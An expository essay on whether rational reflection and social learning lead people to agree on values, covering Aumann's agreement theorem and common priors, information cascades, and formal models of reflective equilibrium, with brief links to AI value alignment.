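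Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should pick a few objectives that people can agree on. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, applies this conclusion to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which might need agreement on all human values. But the general bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of separate objectives, so it is prohibitive only if M is enormous, for instance if people need a different objective for every state. The bound also describes the worst case, and human values could be complicated but still have enough structure for a few well-chosen questions to settle most of them.

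A bigger limitation for value extrapolation is Nayebi's assumption that every agent estimates the same scoring function and can find out the score of any state. In the first version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi said explicitly that the AI aligns to a function the human already prefers. The agents disagree only about how likely the states are. If Anna and Ben score the same state differently, the model can include both scoring functions as separate objectives. Everyone would then come to agree on how well a policy serves each person's preferences, but not on which policy to choose.

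### Should rational people have the same prior?

Since long conversations turned out not to be the obstacle, the result depends mainly on the common prior, which is also the assumption that critics attack most. CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language*, held in June 2026 to mark the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, lists ways of relaxing this assumption among the main lines of later research. Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that when people's priors are close, opinions that are common knowledge must be close too.

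Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people with exactly the same information should believe the same things, so any difference in belief must come from a difference in information. Someone might object that upbringing gives people different priors. Hanson responds in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) by asking what people think of their own upbringing.

Suppose a coin toss decided which of two families would raise Anna. Children in one family grow up giving a claim a 20% chance, and children in the other give it 80%. If Anna accepts that the toss had nothing to do with whether the claim is true, she can't consistently hold on to 20% just because the coin landed that way. Hanson calls a prior pre-rational if it is consistent with what the person believes about how they came to have it. Anna and Ben can both be pre-rational and keep different priors only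 if they disagree about where their priors came from, for example if Anna thinks her family was better at recognising the truth.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson draw the harsher conclusion that most disagreements are dishonest by the standards of the people disagreeing. They argue that people usually keep disagreeing because they assume they reason better than others, an assumption they would criticise in anyone else. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague.

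Aaronson isn't persuaded that there is a common prior to return to. He says that five-year-olds at Sunday school are to some extent acquiring their first prior over possible religions, rather than updating a shared one. He also asks what would fix the prior that everyone ought to share. Human genes can't, because the argument for sharing a prior with other people would also require us to share one with a five-legged extraterrestrial. A rule that favours simple hypotheses depends on an arbitrary choice of language for measuring simplicity. He suggests that a person's prior is partly what makes them that person, and that Anna can calculate what she would think with Ben's prior without having any reason to adopt it. But he doesn't think that every prior is rational, since that would let someone justify almost any belief.

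Hanson's argument may do more to explain moral disagreement than to remove it, because people do dispute the origins of each other's moral views. A secular philosopher may trust views that grew out of open debate, while a believer may trust a tradition that has preserved a revelation. Each can say why their own upbringing was more likely to lead to the truth, so both can meet Hanson's condition. To settle the dispute, they would have to agree on which upbringings lead people to moral truth, and that is hard to judge without already knowing some moral truths.

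Harvey Lederman argues that discussion has focused too much on the common prior. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), he shows that people can share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's opinions and still disagree, if other assumptions in Aumann's proof fail. One of these assumptions is that the shared prior is itself common knowledge. Suppose Anna and Ben both started at 50% on a claim, and private evidence has taken her to 80% and him to 30%. If each thinks the other probably began with a strong hunch and has learnt little since, each will discount the other's opinion, not knowing that they started in the same place. Someone might give simulated reasoners the same prior, but they too would have to know this to learn as much from each other as Aumann's theorem requires.

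### Can views about the good escape the theorem?

Political liberals such as John Rawls hold that reasonable people can keep disagreeing about what makes a life good and still agree on fair rules for living together. They call the reasoning that leads to these rules public reason. In *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, Bosworth and Taylor (2020) ask how idealised, rational citizens could agree on the rules if they can't agree on the good. They list five conditions for Aumann's result and look for one that fails for views about the good but holds for public reason.

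1. **People had common priors at some point.** Bosworth and Taylor use Hanson's argument here. A Catholic and an atheist should investigate how their views arose and give more weight to those that arose where people were more likely to find the truth. Public reason needs common ground as well, so dropping this condition would undermine both.
2. **Communication and calculation cost nothing.** A view of the good is complicated, but Anna only has to tell Ben what she believes, not her reasons. Bosworth and Taylor also point to Aaronson's bound, which doesn't depend on how complicated the subject is.
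3. **People report their opinions sincerely, clearly and fairly precisely.** This is less likely in politics, where people want to win consent. During the Northern Ireland peace process, Unionists accepted Sinn Féin's eligibility on condition that it "gave up violence", and wrongly took this to mean that it had agreed to decommission weapons.
4. **The agreement is about what is true.** Some liberals see public reason as a bargain rather than a search for truth. Bosworth and Taylor answer that the parties must still agree on what the bargain says. As for the good, even people who could defend their values only by citing preferences would claim that it is true that those things are good.
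5. **The opinions have no indexical content.** Indexical words, such as "I" and "here", refer to different things depending on who uses them and where.

Bosworth and Taylor think that only the fifth condition gives liberals what they need. If Will says "I live in the United Kingdom", Anna learns where he lives but has no reason to conclude that she lives there too. They suggest that basic claims about the good work the same way. If someone keeps asking why unemployment is bad, the answers eventually end with something like "satisfaction with one's life is just good", and they end similarly if someone keeps asking Will how he knows that he is the person speaking.

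On this account, Anna and Ben can rationally keep disagreeing about whether pain is fundamentally bad. They still have to agree on whether unemployment causes pain, and on whether unemployment is bad if pain is. Bosworth and Taylor accept that few people think of their values like this. For example, a Christian is unlikely to grant that a Muslim's belief about the value of faith is correct from the Muslim's perspective.

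Their case against the first four conditions is narrower than it may look. They reject a condition if it fails for public reason as well as for the good, because a political liberal needs a condition that holds for public reason but fails for the good. Someone who only wants to know whether reflection ends moral disagreement doesn't need that contrast. Perhaps people's priors differ too much for them to agree on either subject.

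The argument for indexical content isn't very strong either. Explanations in arithmetic also end with something that "just is" so, and nobody concludes from this that two plus two is four only from the speaker's perspective. Bosworth and Taylor compare knowledge of value to the case of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns something no report could have taught her. But anyone else leaving that room would learn the same thing. If values were like that, people might come to agree after having the same experiences.

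People can still learn from each other when their claims are indexical. Anna learns nothing about the place where she lives if Will makes his remark over the telephone, but she learns a good deal if he makes it across a garden fence. Similarly, if Ben resembles Anna and came to value solitude after years of thought, that is evidence about what she would come to value.

### What if values are preferences?

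Many people would say that the theorem doesn't apply to values. If Anna wants to give away 2% of her income and Ben wants to give away 10%, they may still assign the same probability to every claim. Aaronson quotes the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who was glad he didn't like spinach, "because if I liked it I'd eat it, and I just hate it". No information about how much other people enjoy spinach would have shown that Darrow was wrong to hate it.

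Bosworth and Taylor reply that people believe their moral views are true, and that the theorem covers any belief, even a mistaken one. That is correct, but it doesn't make people's values agree. The theorem's implications depend on what "giving 10% is good" means.

- If it states a fact that doesn't depend on who is speaking, people who meet the theorem's conditions must give it the same probability.
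- If it reports the speaker's own preference, Ben's statement is about Ben. Anna can fully accept it and still want to give 2%.
- If it claims an objective fact and there are no such facts, ideal Bayesians might all come to think that it is probably false. They would agree, but they would go on wanting different things.

We can't tell from the theorem which of these is right. In the last two cases, people who met all its conditions would agree on every matter of fact, including what each of them prefers, but could still give away different amounts.

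In all three cases, what Anna would want if she knew more and thought for longer remains a factual question. People with a common prior can't agree to disagree about it, just as they can't about a coin. So the theorem gives some support to the hope that rational investigators could agree on each person's extrapolated values, but no reason to expect different people's extrapolated values to be the same.

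## How can a group converge on a mistake?

People can often see what others do without learning why. For example, someone may notice that three colleagues have stopped eating meat but not know how sure they were or what persuaded them. When people choose in turn and see only earlier choices, it can be rational for everyone after the first few to ignore their own evidence. The whole group then makes the same choice because of what two or three people happened to know.

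In an information cascade, each person makes the same choice whatever their own evidence indicates. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the effect in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently modelled it the same year, as "herd behavior".

### Two people can decide for everyone

Suppose people decide in turn whether to give to a charity that digs wells or one that runs clinics. Everyone wants to support whichever saves more lives, and before anyone reads any evidence, the two are equally likely to be better. Each person privately reads a different report, which names the better charity two times in three. People can see earlier choices but not the reports behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own report.

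Anna goes first and follows her report. If Ben's report favours the other charity, the evidence is balanced, so he follows his own report. Everyone after them can therefore infer both reports from their choices. The same is true of later choices as long as neither charity leads by more than one. But when one charity leads by two, the next person should choose it even if their own report favours the other, because that report cancels only one of the two reports behind the lead. This person's choice reveals nothing about their report, so the next person is in the same position, as is everyone after that.

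In the table, the clinics are in fact better.

| Person | Report favours | Choice | Probability for clinics, if everyone announced theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Clinics | Clinics | 67% |
| Ben | Wells | Wells | 50% |
| Chloe | Wells | Wells | 33% |
| Dan | Wells | Wells | 20% |
| Eve | Clinics | Wells | 33% |
| Faye | Clinics | Wells | 50% |
| Gus | Clinics | Wells | 67% |

Four of the seven reports favour clinics, but six of the seven people choose wells. If the same reports arrived in reverse order, all seven people would choose clinics.

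We can calculate how often a cascade is wrong by starting from a tie and considering people two at a time. Both reports are right with probability 4/9, which starts a correct cascade, and both are wrong with probability 1/9, which starts a wrong one. Otherwise the two people choose differently and the group returns to a tie. Correct cascades are therefore four times as likely as wrong ones, so the group settles on the worse charity with probability 1/5, however many people follow. If each report is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

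A cascade starts after 3.6 people on average, and 98% of groups are in one after ten people. The chance of a wrong cascade depends somewhat on the rule for ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The probability of a wrong cascade is then 2/7 by their formula, because the second person's choice may reflect only the coin.

Followers are wrong less often than a person who decides alone, who would be wrong a third of the time. But if 101 people pooled their reports and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

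Cascades can form even when people have more than two options. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe Banerjee's version, in which people choose any point on a line and gain only if they pick exactly the right one. Since a near miss is worth nothing, people copy an earlier choice exactly instead of adjusting it towards their own evidence. When near misses do have value, people usually adjust, so each choice reveals something about the evidence behind it. Cascades may therefore be less likely when people decide how much to give away than when they decide whether to give at all.

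### Who should choose first?

A group can do worse because its first member is better informed. Suppose Anna's report is right 70% of the time, everyone else's is still right two-thirds of the time, and everyone knows this. Ben now has more reason to trust Anna's choice than his own report, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The group is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%.

The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. Juniors could then vote before they knew what their seniors thought.

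Another remedy is to hide early choices until enough people have chosen. If the first 101 people can't see each other's choices, about a third will choose wrongly, but later people will rarely do so. Someone simulating many people's moral reflection could use this method with little harm, because nobody has to live with the early simulated choices.

### A million followers add no evidence

Suppose the first two people chose wells and a million others followed. A rational newcomer knows that the million later choices add nothing to the public evidence, which is still only two reports. The odds in favour of wells are therefore only 4 to 1.

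Suppose an independent public study, which is right 90% of the time, then favours clinics. The odds become 9 to 4 in favour of clinics. A private report favouring wells can't outweigh that, so the next person gives to clinics regardless of their own report, and a cascade towards clinics begins. Even a public study no more reliable than a private report would be enough to make the next person follow their own evidence again.

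Occasional public evidence can correct many mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 people whose private evidence was right 75% of the time. The groups ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public releases of evidence, 86% with an average of one release per group, and 98% with an average of ten.

They suggest that this fragility may explain why some customs change so quickly. For example, Americans regarded unmarried couples who lived together as scandalous in the 1950s but hardly noticed them by the 1980s. But a sudden change doesn't prove that the old custom was a cascade, because a custom that people obeyed mainly to avoid disapproval could also collapse quickly once enough of them were close to giving it up.

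### When can't a wrong consensus last?

Mistakes can be permanent in the charity example because no single report can shift the odds by more than a factor of 2. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the outcome depends on whether private evidence has such a limit. If there is no limit to how strong the evidence can be in either direction, then with probability 1 everyone from some point on makes the right choice.

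Mossel and Tamuz prove this, and also that a group can settle on the wrong choice if the strength of evidence is limited. If nobody's evidence can shift the odds by more than a factor of 10, nobody will dissent once earlier choices have pushed the public odds past 10 to 1. The odds then stop moving, although there is still some chance that the majority is wrong.

If there is no limit on how strong one person's evidence can be, the next person might always have evidence that outweighs everything before it. If that person dissents, others can infer how strong the evidence must have been. After a thousand people in a row have chosen wells, a single rational person who chooses clinics makes everyone watching think clinics are at least as likely as wells to be the better choice. Wrong runs eventually end in this way. Correct runs can last because evidence is so rarely both very strong and misleading.

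It is hard to say what would count as arbitrarily strong private evidence about a moral question. A decisive argument might, but someone who had one could explain it, and the others would no longer have to learn from choices alone. For dissent to correct the group, observers must also take it as a sign of strong evidence. When someone rejects a moral custom that everyone else follows, people may attribute it to eccentricity or unusual values, and the dissenter will then change few minds.

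### Sharing probabilities instead of choices

The last column of the table shows what would happen if people announced their probabilities. Eve chooses wells whatever her report, but her probability for clinics is 33% if her report favours them and 11% if it doesn't. Announcing that probability would therefore reveal her report, and the group would favour clinics by the time Gus spoke.

In *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) prove that when a group agrees on a probability, it is exactly the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence, however they came to agree. This holds if each person's evidence is independent of the others' given the truth. Under the same condition, the group's chance of favouring the wrong answer falls exponentially as the group grows.

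That condition fails in the earlier example of the two coins, where Anna and Ben agreed on 50% without learning whether the coins matched. If the coins match, how one landed determines how the other landed.

Agreement on a choice guarantees much less. Mossel and Tamuz imagine a Senate of 100 people who pool their evidence, while everyone else sees only the Senate's verdict and one piece of private evidence. Everyone follows the Senate, so the chance that they are all wrong stays the same however large the population is. With a panel of three people and the reports from the charity example, the majority verdict is right 74% of the time. The verdict is more reliable than any single report, so a million people could all follow the panel and be wrong 26% of the time.

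A group can avoid this even if its members see only each other's choices. Mossel and colleagues consider networks in which watching is always mutual and people keep revising their choices. If evidence is varied enough that exact ties never arise, the people agree, and in a large network they are almost certainly right, even when the strength of evidence is limited. A lasting mistake in a large group therefore requires some other problem, such as people choosing only once, or everyone watching a small group that doesn't watch them back.

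### Can an observer tell whether a consensus rests on anything?

In the models so far, everyone's private evidence is at least slightly informative. Huang (2024), in *Learning About Informativeness*, examines what happens if it might be pure noise. People choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right, and all their evidence comes from the same kind of source, which is either informative or useless. They act as if the evidence is informative, because they lose nothing by following it if it is useless. An outside observer sees all the choices and tries to work out whether the source is informative.

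The answer depends on how often noise looks like strong evidence. Suppose informative evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 if the first option is right and on −1 if the second is. Noise follows a bell curve centred on 0.

- If the useless evidence has a standard deviation above 1, it often looks strong enough to overturn a run of identical choices. People keep switching forever, and the observer eventually becomes sure that the source is useless.
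- If its standard deviation is 1 or less, such overturning evidence is rarer. People may settle on one option although nobody ever had any real evidence for it, and the observer can't always tell this consensus from a well-founded one.

In simulations with a useless source, the average probability the observer gave to the source being informative fell to about 0.3 after 60 choices when the noise was wide, but levelled off at about 0.48 when it was narrow. If one option starts out more likely than the other, the observer is not guaranteed to become certain in either case.

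In Huang's model, a group can reach consensus even when its source of evidence is useless, which matters for anyone who treats moral consensus as evidence. If people's moral intuitions tracked nothing but were fairly mild, a society could still settle on common practices, and a historian who saw only those practices might not be able to tell. Endless disagreement does show in the model that the source is useless, which is roughly what the argument from disagreement against moral facts assumes.

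### Conformity and naive herding

People may also copy each other because they want to fit in, fear punishment, or need to coordinate, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. Someone with these motives may copy the majority while believing it is wrong, whereas people in a cascade copy it because they think it is probably right. Pressure to conform usually grows as more people join, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a cascade needn't get stronger.

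In naive herding, people try to learn from others but treat copied choices as independent. Suppose twelve people in a row have chosen wells. A rational newcomer knows that only the first two choices reveal anything and puts the odds that wells are better at 4 to 1. A naive newcomer counts all twelve and puts the odds at 4,096 to 1. Counting repeated information this way makes the group much harder to correct. The public study that reversed the rational cascade would leave the naive newcomer almost certain that wells were better.

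Huang cites work by Bohren (2016) in which people fail to account for the connection between earlier choices. The degree of this failure can change the outcome, so knowing that people are somewhat naive isn't enough to predict it.

### What do people do in experiments?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic laboratory test of information cascades in 1997. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then guessed in turn which urn it was, knowing the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made them possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, added versions with majority rule and with rewards for conformity, and also saw substantial cascades. But when conformity pays, people have a reason to match others even if they trust their own evidence more, so matching guesses are weaker evidence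 that people are learning from each other.

Identical choices don't prove that people are ignoring their own evidence, because they might all have dissented if that evidence had been stronger. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

Later analyses found that people follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. Most participants didn't follow others when doing so would have been the better choice.

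Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, confirmed the bias but found it smaller than Weizsäcker had. Weizsäcker's method in effect estimated the accuracy of the private evidence from the data, although participants had been told the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures with a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants needed a 61% chance that their own evidence was wrong, instead of Weizsäcker's 68%, before they went against it half the time. Participants made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own evidence.

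This bias can help the group. In the charity example, someone who faces a lead of two with a contrary report should put the odds that their report is wrong at 2 to 1. If people go against their own evidence only when the odds are higher than that, as Weizsäcker's estimate suggests, this person sticks to the report and so reveals it to everyone else. A cascade then needs a lead of three, and the chance that it is wrong falls from 1/5 to 1/9. The person who stuck to their report does worse, because they are right one time in three instead of two times in three.

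## Does reflection settle on a single coherent view?

In the models so far, people change their minds because they hear other people's opinions or see new evidence. They can also change their minds alone, by noticing that their own views conflict. If Anna believes that distance doesn't affect the duty to help, but feels that duty towards strangers nearby and not towards strangers abroad, she has a reason to reconsider one of these views.

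A person is in reflective equilibrium when their particular judgments and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this adjustment in 1955 for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. It is now a standard method in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers are probably using it whenever they support principles with arguments and examples. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they can change either one.

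Critics of reflective equilibrium object that people who start from different judgments may end up in different equilibria. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) traces this objection from Peter Singer and Richard Brandt in the 1970s to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath in 2010. If the method mostly makes people's existing beliefs more coherent, it won't resolve their disagreements, and two conflicting moral views could both count as justified. Other critics think people could reach different equilibria even from the same starting point, because there is often more than one reasonable way to remove a conflict among beliefs.

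Kelly and McGrath distinguish between whether one person can reach only one equilibrium and whether different people reach the same one. If Anna could reach several equilibria from the same judgments, she and Ben might end up disagreeing even if they started with identical views. If each of them could reach only one equilibrium, they might still disagree if they started with different views.

### A score for coherence

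These questions were hard to answer while the method was only a metaphor. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into a formal model of one person thinking about one topic. The model has a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that link them.

The person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may conflict in ways that only the arguments reveal. The person also has a theory, a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three scores measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

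- **Account** measures how closely the commitments match what follows from the theory.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles have many consequences.
- **Faithfulness** measures how many of the person's first commitments survive. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Each score equals 1 − x², where x measures how far the person falls short. For account, x is the person's total penalty points divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations. They get one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which they have no view. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from them. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences.

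The total is a weighted average of the three scores. The weight on faithfulness works much like attachment to initial opinions in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, except that here no one else is influencing the person.

Reflection alternates between two steps. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total with their current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest total with that theory. At each step, they keep what they have if no alternative gives a higher total, and choose at random if several improvements tie for best.

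This process must stop because there are only finitely many states, and every change raises the total, so the person can never return to an earlier state. With four sentences, for example, there are 81 possible sets of commitments, because the person can accept each sentence, reject it or stay neutral.

The person therefore always reaches a fixed point, but it isn't always the best state available. Changing only the theory or only the commitments might not improve it, even when changing both at once would. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a "full" reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible total and its commitments are exactly what follows from the theory.

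### Anna and the trolley

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences from a reconstruction of an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In two of them, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen.

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed on false charges, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander at a switch may divert the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
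3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

Suppose Anna starts by accepting the first three sentences. The fourth implies the first and third but contradicts the second. The table compares her options with weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness.

| Anna's commitments | Anna's theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
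|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | The same three sentences | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | Sentence 4 alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Sentences 1, 3 and 4, and the negation of 2 | Sentence 4 alone | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Anna could use her three judgments as three separate principles. They would account for her commitments almost perfectly, but they aren't very systematic. Sentence 4 fits her commitments less well, because it contradicts one of them (1 point) and she hasn't accepted the sentence itself (0.3 points). Its account score is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Its simplicity more than makes up for the poorer fit, so she adopts it. She then accepts it as a commitment and gives up her view that the bystander may divert the trolley. No further change would help, and she is in full equilibrium.

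The result depends on the weights. If Anna puts 0.70 on account and 0.20 on systematicity, the three separate principles beat sentence 4 by 0.946 to 0.926. She then rejects sentence 4, keeps her view about the switch, and stops with a total of 0.95. Adopting sentence 4 and giving up her view about the switch would score 0.994, but she can't reach that combination by changing her theory and her commitments in turn.

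So with the same judgments and arguments, a small difference in how much Anna values simplicity reverses her verdict on the switch. Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. They suggest that each person might choose their own, but accept that the method would then give less specific advice and could seem arbitrary.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In one example, a person accepts five judgments, and two incompatible principles could organise them. Each principle implies three of the judgments, contradicts one and has no bearing on the fifth. The principles are equally good, so an early random choice determines which one the person ends up with. The two possible final views share only one of the original judgments.

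### How often do two people reach the same view?

Freivogel ran this model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences. For each set, two simulated people started from different random commitments and reflected separately, for 26,000 starts in total. All of them used the weights from the first trolley example, which Freivogel chose because they often lead to full equilibrium.

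The person could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of these starts, and only one from 10,440 of those. So if one person's reflection reaches full equilibrium, it usually has only one possible outcome.

Two people converged much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible full equilibrium, but only 648 pairs (27%) reached the same one. That is low, given that both people in each pair had the same arguments and the same weights. Defenders of the method often say that people will agree more if they also consider background theories, for instance about human psychology, which is called wide reflective equilibrium. In the model, background theories help determine which arguments are valid. These pairs already shared those arguments and still mostly ended up with different views.

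Freivogel argues that requiring identical views is too strict, and also counts pairs of compatible views, which one person could hold together without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. But many of the random starting views were self-contradictory, and a self-contradictory view isn't compatible with any other. Part of the rise therefore comes from people correcting their own contradictions, not from moving closer to each other.

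Reflection also created some conflicts. Among pairs that were compatible at first, 17% of the outcomes were incompatible. This can happen when the only theories that cover both people's commitments are complicated. Each person then prefers a simpler theory, and the two theories clash. So two people whose present values are compatible may still have incompatible values after reflection.

Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical views. Two people who take a stand on all seven sentences and agree on four would score 0.57.

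### Does anything go?

Freivogel tested whether the method can justify almost any view, as some critics fear, by trying all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different outcomes, so reflection rules out most combinations of views.

It didn't rule out any single view. In all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in some outcome, and so did its negation.

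This follows from how the model scores views. Suppose someone starts by accepting one principle and everything that follows from it. If they use that principle as their theory, they score 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness. They are already in full equilibrium and have no reason, under the model, to change. This is true of any principle that is consistent with the arguments, however terrible. A fanatic who has drawn every conclusion from one cruel principle scores higher than Anna, who gave up a judgment to make her views fit together.

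The scoring probably also explains why there are so few outcomes. Theories with a single principle score highest for systematicity, and seven sentences and their negations allow only 14 such theories. Freivogel found that agreement depends heavily on how much people value systematicity.

| Weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same view | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of outcomes |
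|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

(The starting figures differ because Freivogel counts only pairs in which both people can reach a full equilibrium.)

People in this model agree more when they share a strong preference for simple theories. That preference may be reasonable, but if the best moral view is complicated, it would lead people to agree on a mistaken view. And someone who thinks morality has many independent principles has little reason to accept the preference.

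### What if people change one view at a time?

Anna could compare every possible theory about four sentences, but nobody can do this for a real moral question. One detailed application of the method, to a precautionary principle, has more than a hundred elements. Goodman also seems to have imagined people making one small change at a time.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants, two of which let people change their view of only one sentence at each step. They examined 576,000 combinations of model, arguments, weights and starting commitments, each with six to nine sentences. In 58% of these, more than one state tied for the highest possible score, so even a perfect reasoner would often have found no single best view.

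When people could compare all the options, about three quarters of the places where they stopped were among the best states. When they changed one sentence at a time, the share was 33% to 45%, depending on the variant, and it fell as the number of sentences grew. Those who didn't reach one of the best states stopped because no small change would help, although a larger one would have.

A person who has stopped changing their mind may therefore be far from the most coherent view available to them. A simulation of their reflection could stop at the same point, and anyone running it could mistake that for the end of the process. They could check by restarting the simulation from nearby views or allowing larger changes, but they would then have to decide whether the person would accept such a jump.

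### The order in which people meet cases

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no answers. For a duty to help, the questions might be whether the person in need is nearby, whether they are visible, whether helping requires little sacrifice, whether it is sure to work, and whether nobody else can help.

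Each agent has a rule made up of a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of answers in which another case can differ from the paradigm and still be covered. Agents also have intuitions about some cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the paradigm or the tolerance, drop the intuition, or come back to the case later. If the conflict remains on the second attempt, the agent drops the intuition. Agents never revisit a case they have decided, and any new rule has to respect their earlier verdicts. They therefore always reach an equilibrium in which the rule fits every verdict.

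Suppose Ben's paradigm is a case where all five answers are yes, and his rule allows one difference. He prefers to resolve conflicts by changing the paradigm. He will consider two people: one is far away and out of sight, and the other is nearby but could also be helped by others. He feels a duty to the distant person and has no intuition about the nearby one.

- If he considers the distant person first, his rule says there is no duty, because two answers differ from his paradigm. He changes the paradigm to someone who is far away but visible, and the rule now covers the distant person. The nearby person differs from the new paradigm in two answers, so he decides that he has no duty to help them.
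- If he considers the nearby person first, his original rule covers them and he accepts a duty. When he comes to the distant person, every change of paradigm that would cover them would reverse the verdict he has just reached. He drops his intuition and decides that he has no duty to the distant person.

Ben reaches opposite verdicts on both people, although he starts with the same rule and the same intuitions each time.

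Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who reflected separately. When the agents started with different rules, they ended with close to ten different rules on average. This is about what chance would produce, since ten agents who each picked at random from the 128 possible rules that neither accept every case nor reject every case would hold 9.7 different rules on average.

The agents did well at reaching the same rule when they shared all of the following:

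- the rule they started with
- their tendencies for dealing with conflicts
- a ranking of which features of a case matter most
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases.

Even then, agents who chose at random how to handle each conflict did worse than agents who mostly stuck to one strategy. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had this much in common. Their results also challenge Kelly and McGrath's explanation of why people disagree, because agents with the same starting points can still drift apart.

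Having more intuitions made agreement less likely, because in this model each intuition is another possible conflict with the rule, and agents can resolve each conflict in several ways. Agreement was more likely if the intuitions followed a pattern, so that agents felt a duty only in cases that had a certain key feature. But this made a difference only when agents had intuitions about no more than roughly a tenth of the cases.

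Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model to make equilibrium easy to reach, so they argue that real people should find it even harder to agree. Their argument is convincing about whether one person reaches equilibrium, but less so about whether different people agree. Because the model's agents can't revisit cases, any accident in the order of the early cases affects all their later verdicts. Real people can revisit cases, so if Ben remembered his intuition about the distant person, he might reconsider the case of the nearby person, and the order would then matter less.

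### Why the two models give different results

Agreement is rarer in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model partly because its agents know less. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, an agent sees the whole topic at once and can revise any judgment at any time, so chance matters only when options tie. Agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model make a choice at every conflict, and each choice has lasting effects. Actual moral thinking seems to fall between the two, because people meet cases one by one but can change their minds about them later.

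The models also differ in whether agents have a reason to prefer some theories to others. Freivogel's simulated people all favour simple theories, which narrows their options to roughly the same few. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, every rule consists of one paradigm and one tolerance, so no rule is simpler than another and simplicity cannot narrow the options. This suggests that making people's views coherent does little to bring them into agreement unless they also share standards for choosing between coherent views.

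Neither model lets agents talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents would agree much faster if they could share their rules and verdicts. They point to courts, where earlier decisions guide later ones, and to teachers who tell students which answer to a thought experiment is most widely accepted. Sharing would probably produce agreement, but as in an information cascade, it would do so because early verdicts steer later ones. Judges who follow precedent might all agree on a rule that depends on which case happened to reach court first.

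Conversation could also disturb an equilibrium. Freivogel notes that defenders of the method, such as the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman, want people to take known disagreements into account. If Anna learns that Ben has reached the opposite view by equally careful reflection, she may have a reason to start again. Freivogel leaves it to later models to show whether this would lead to agreement or polarization.

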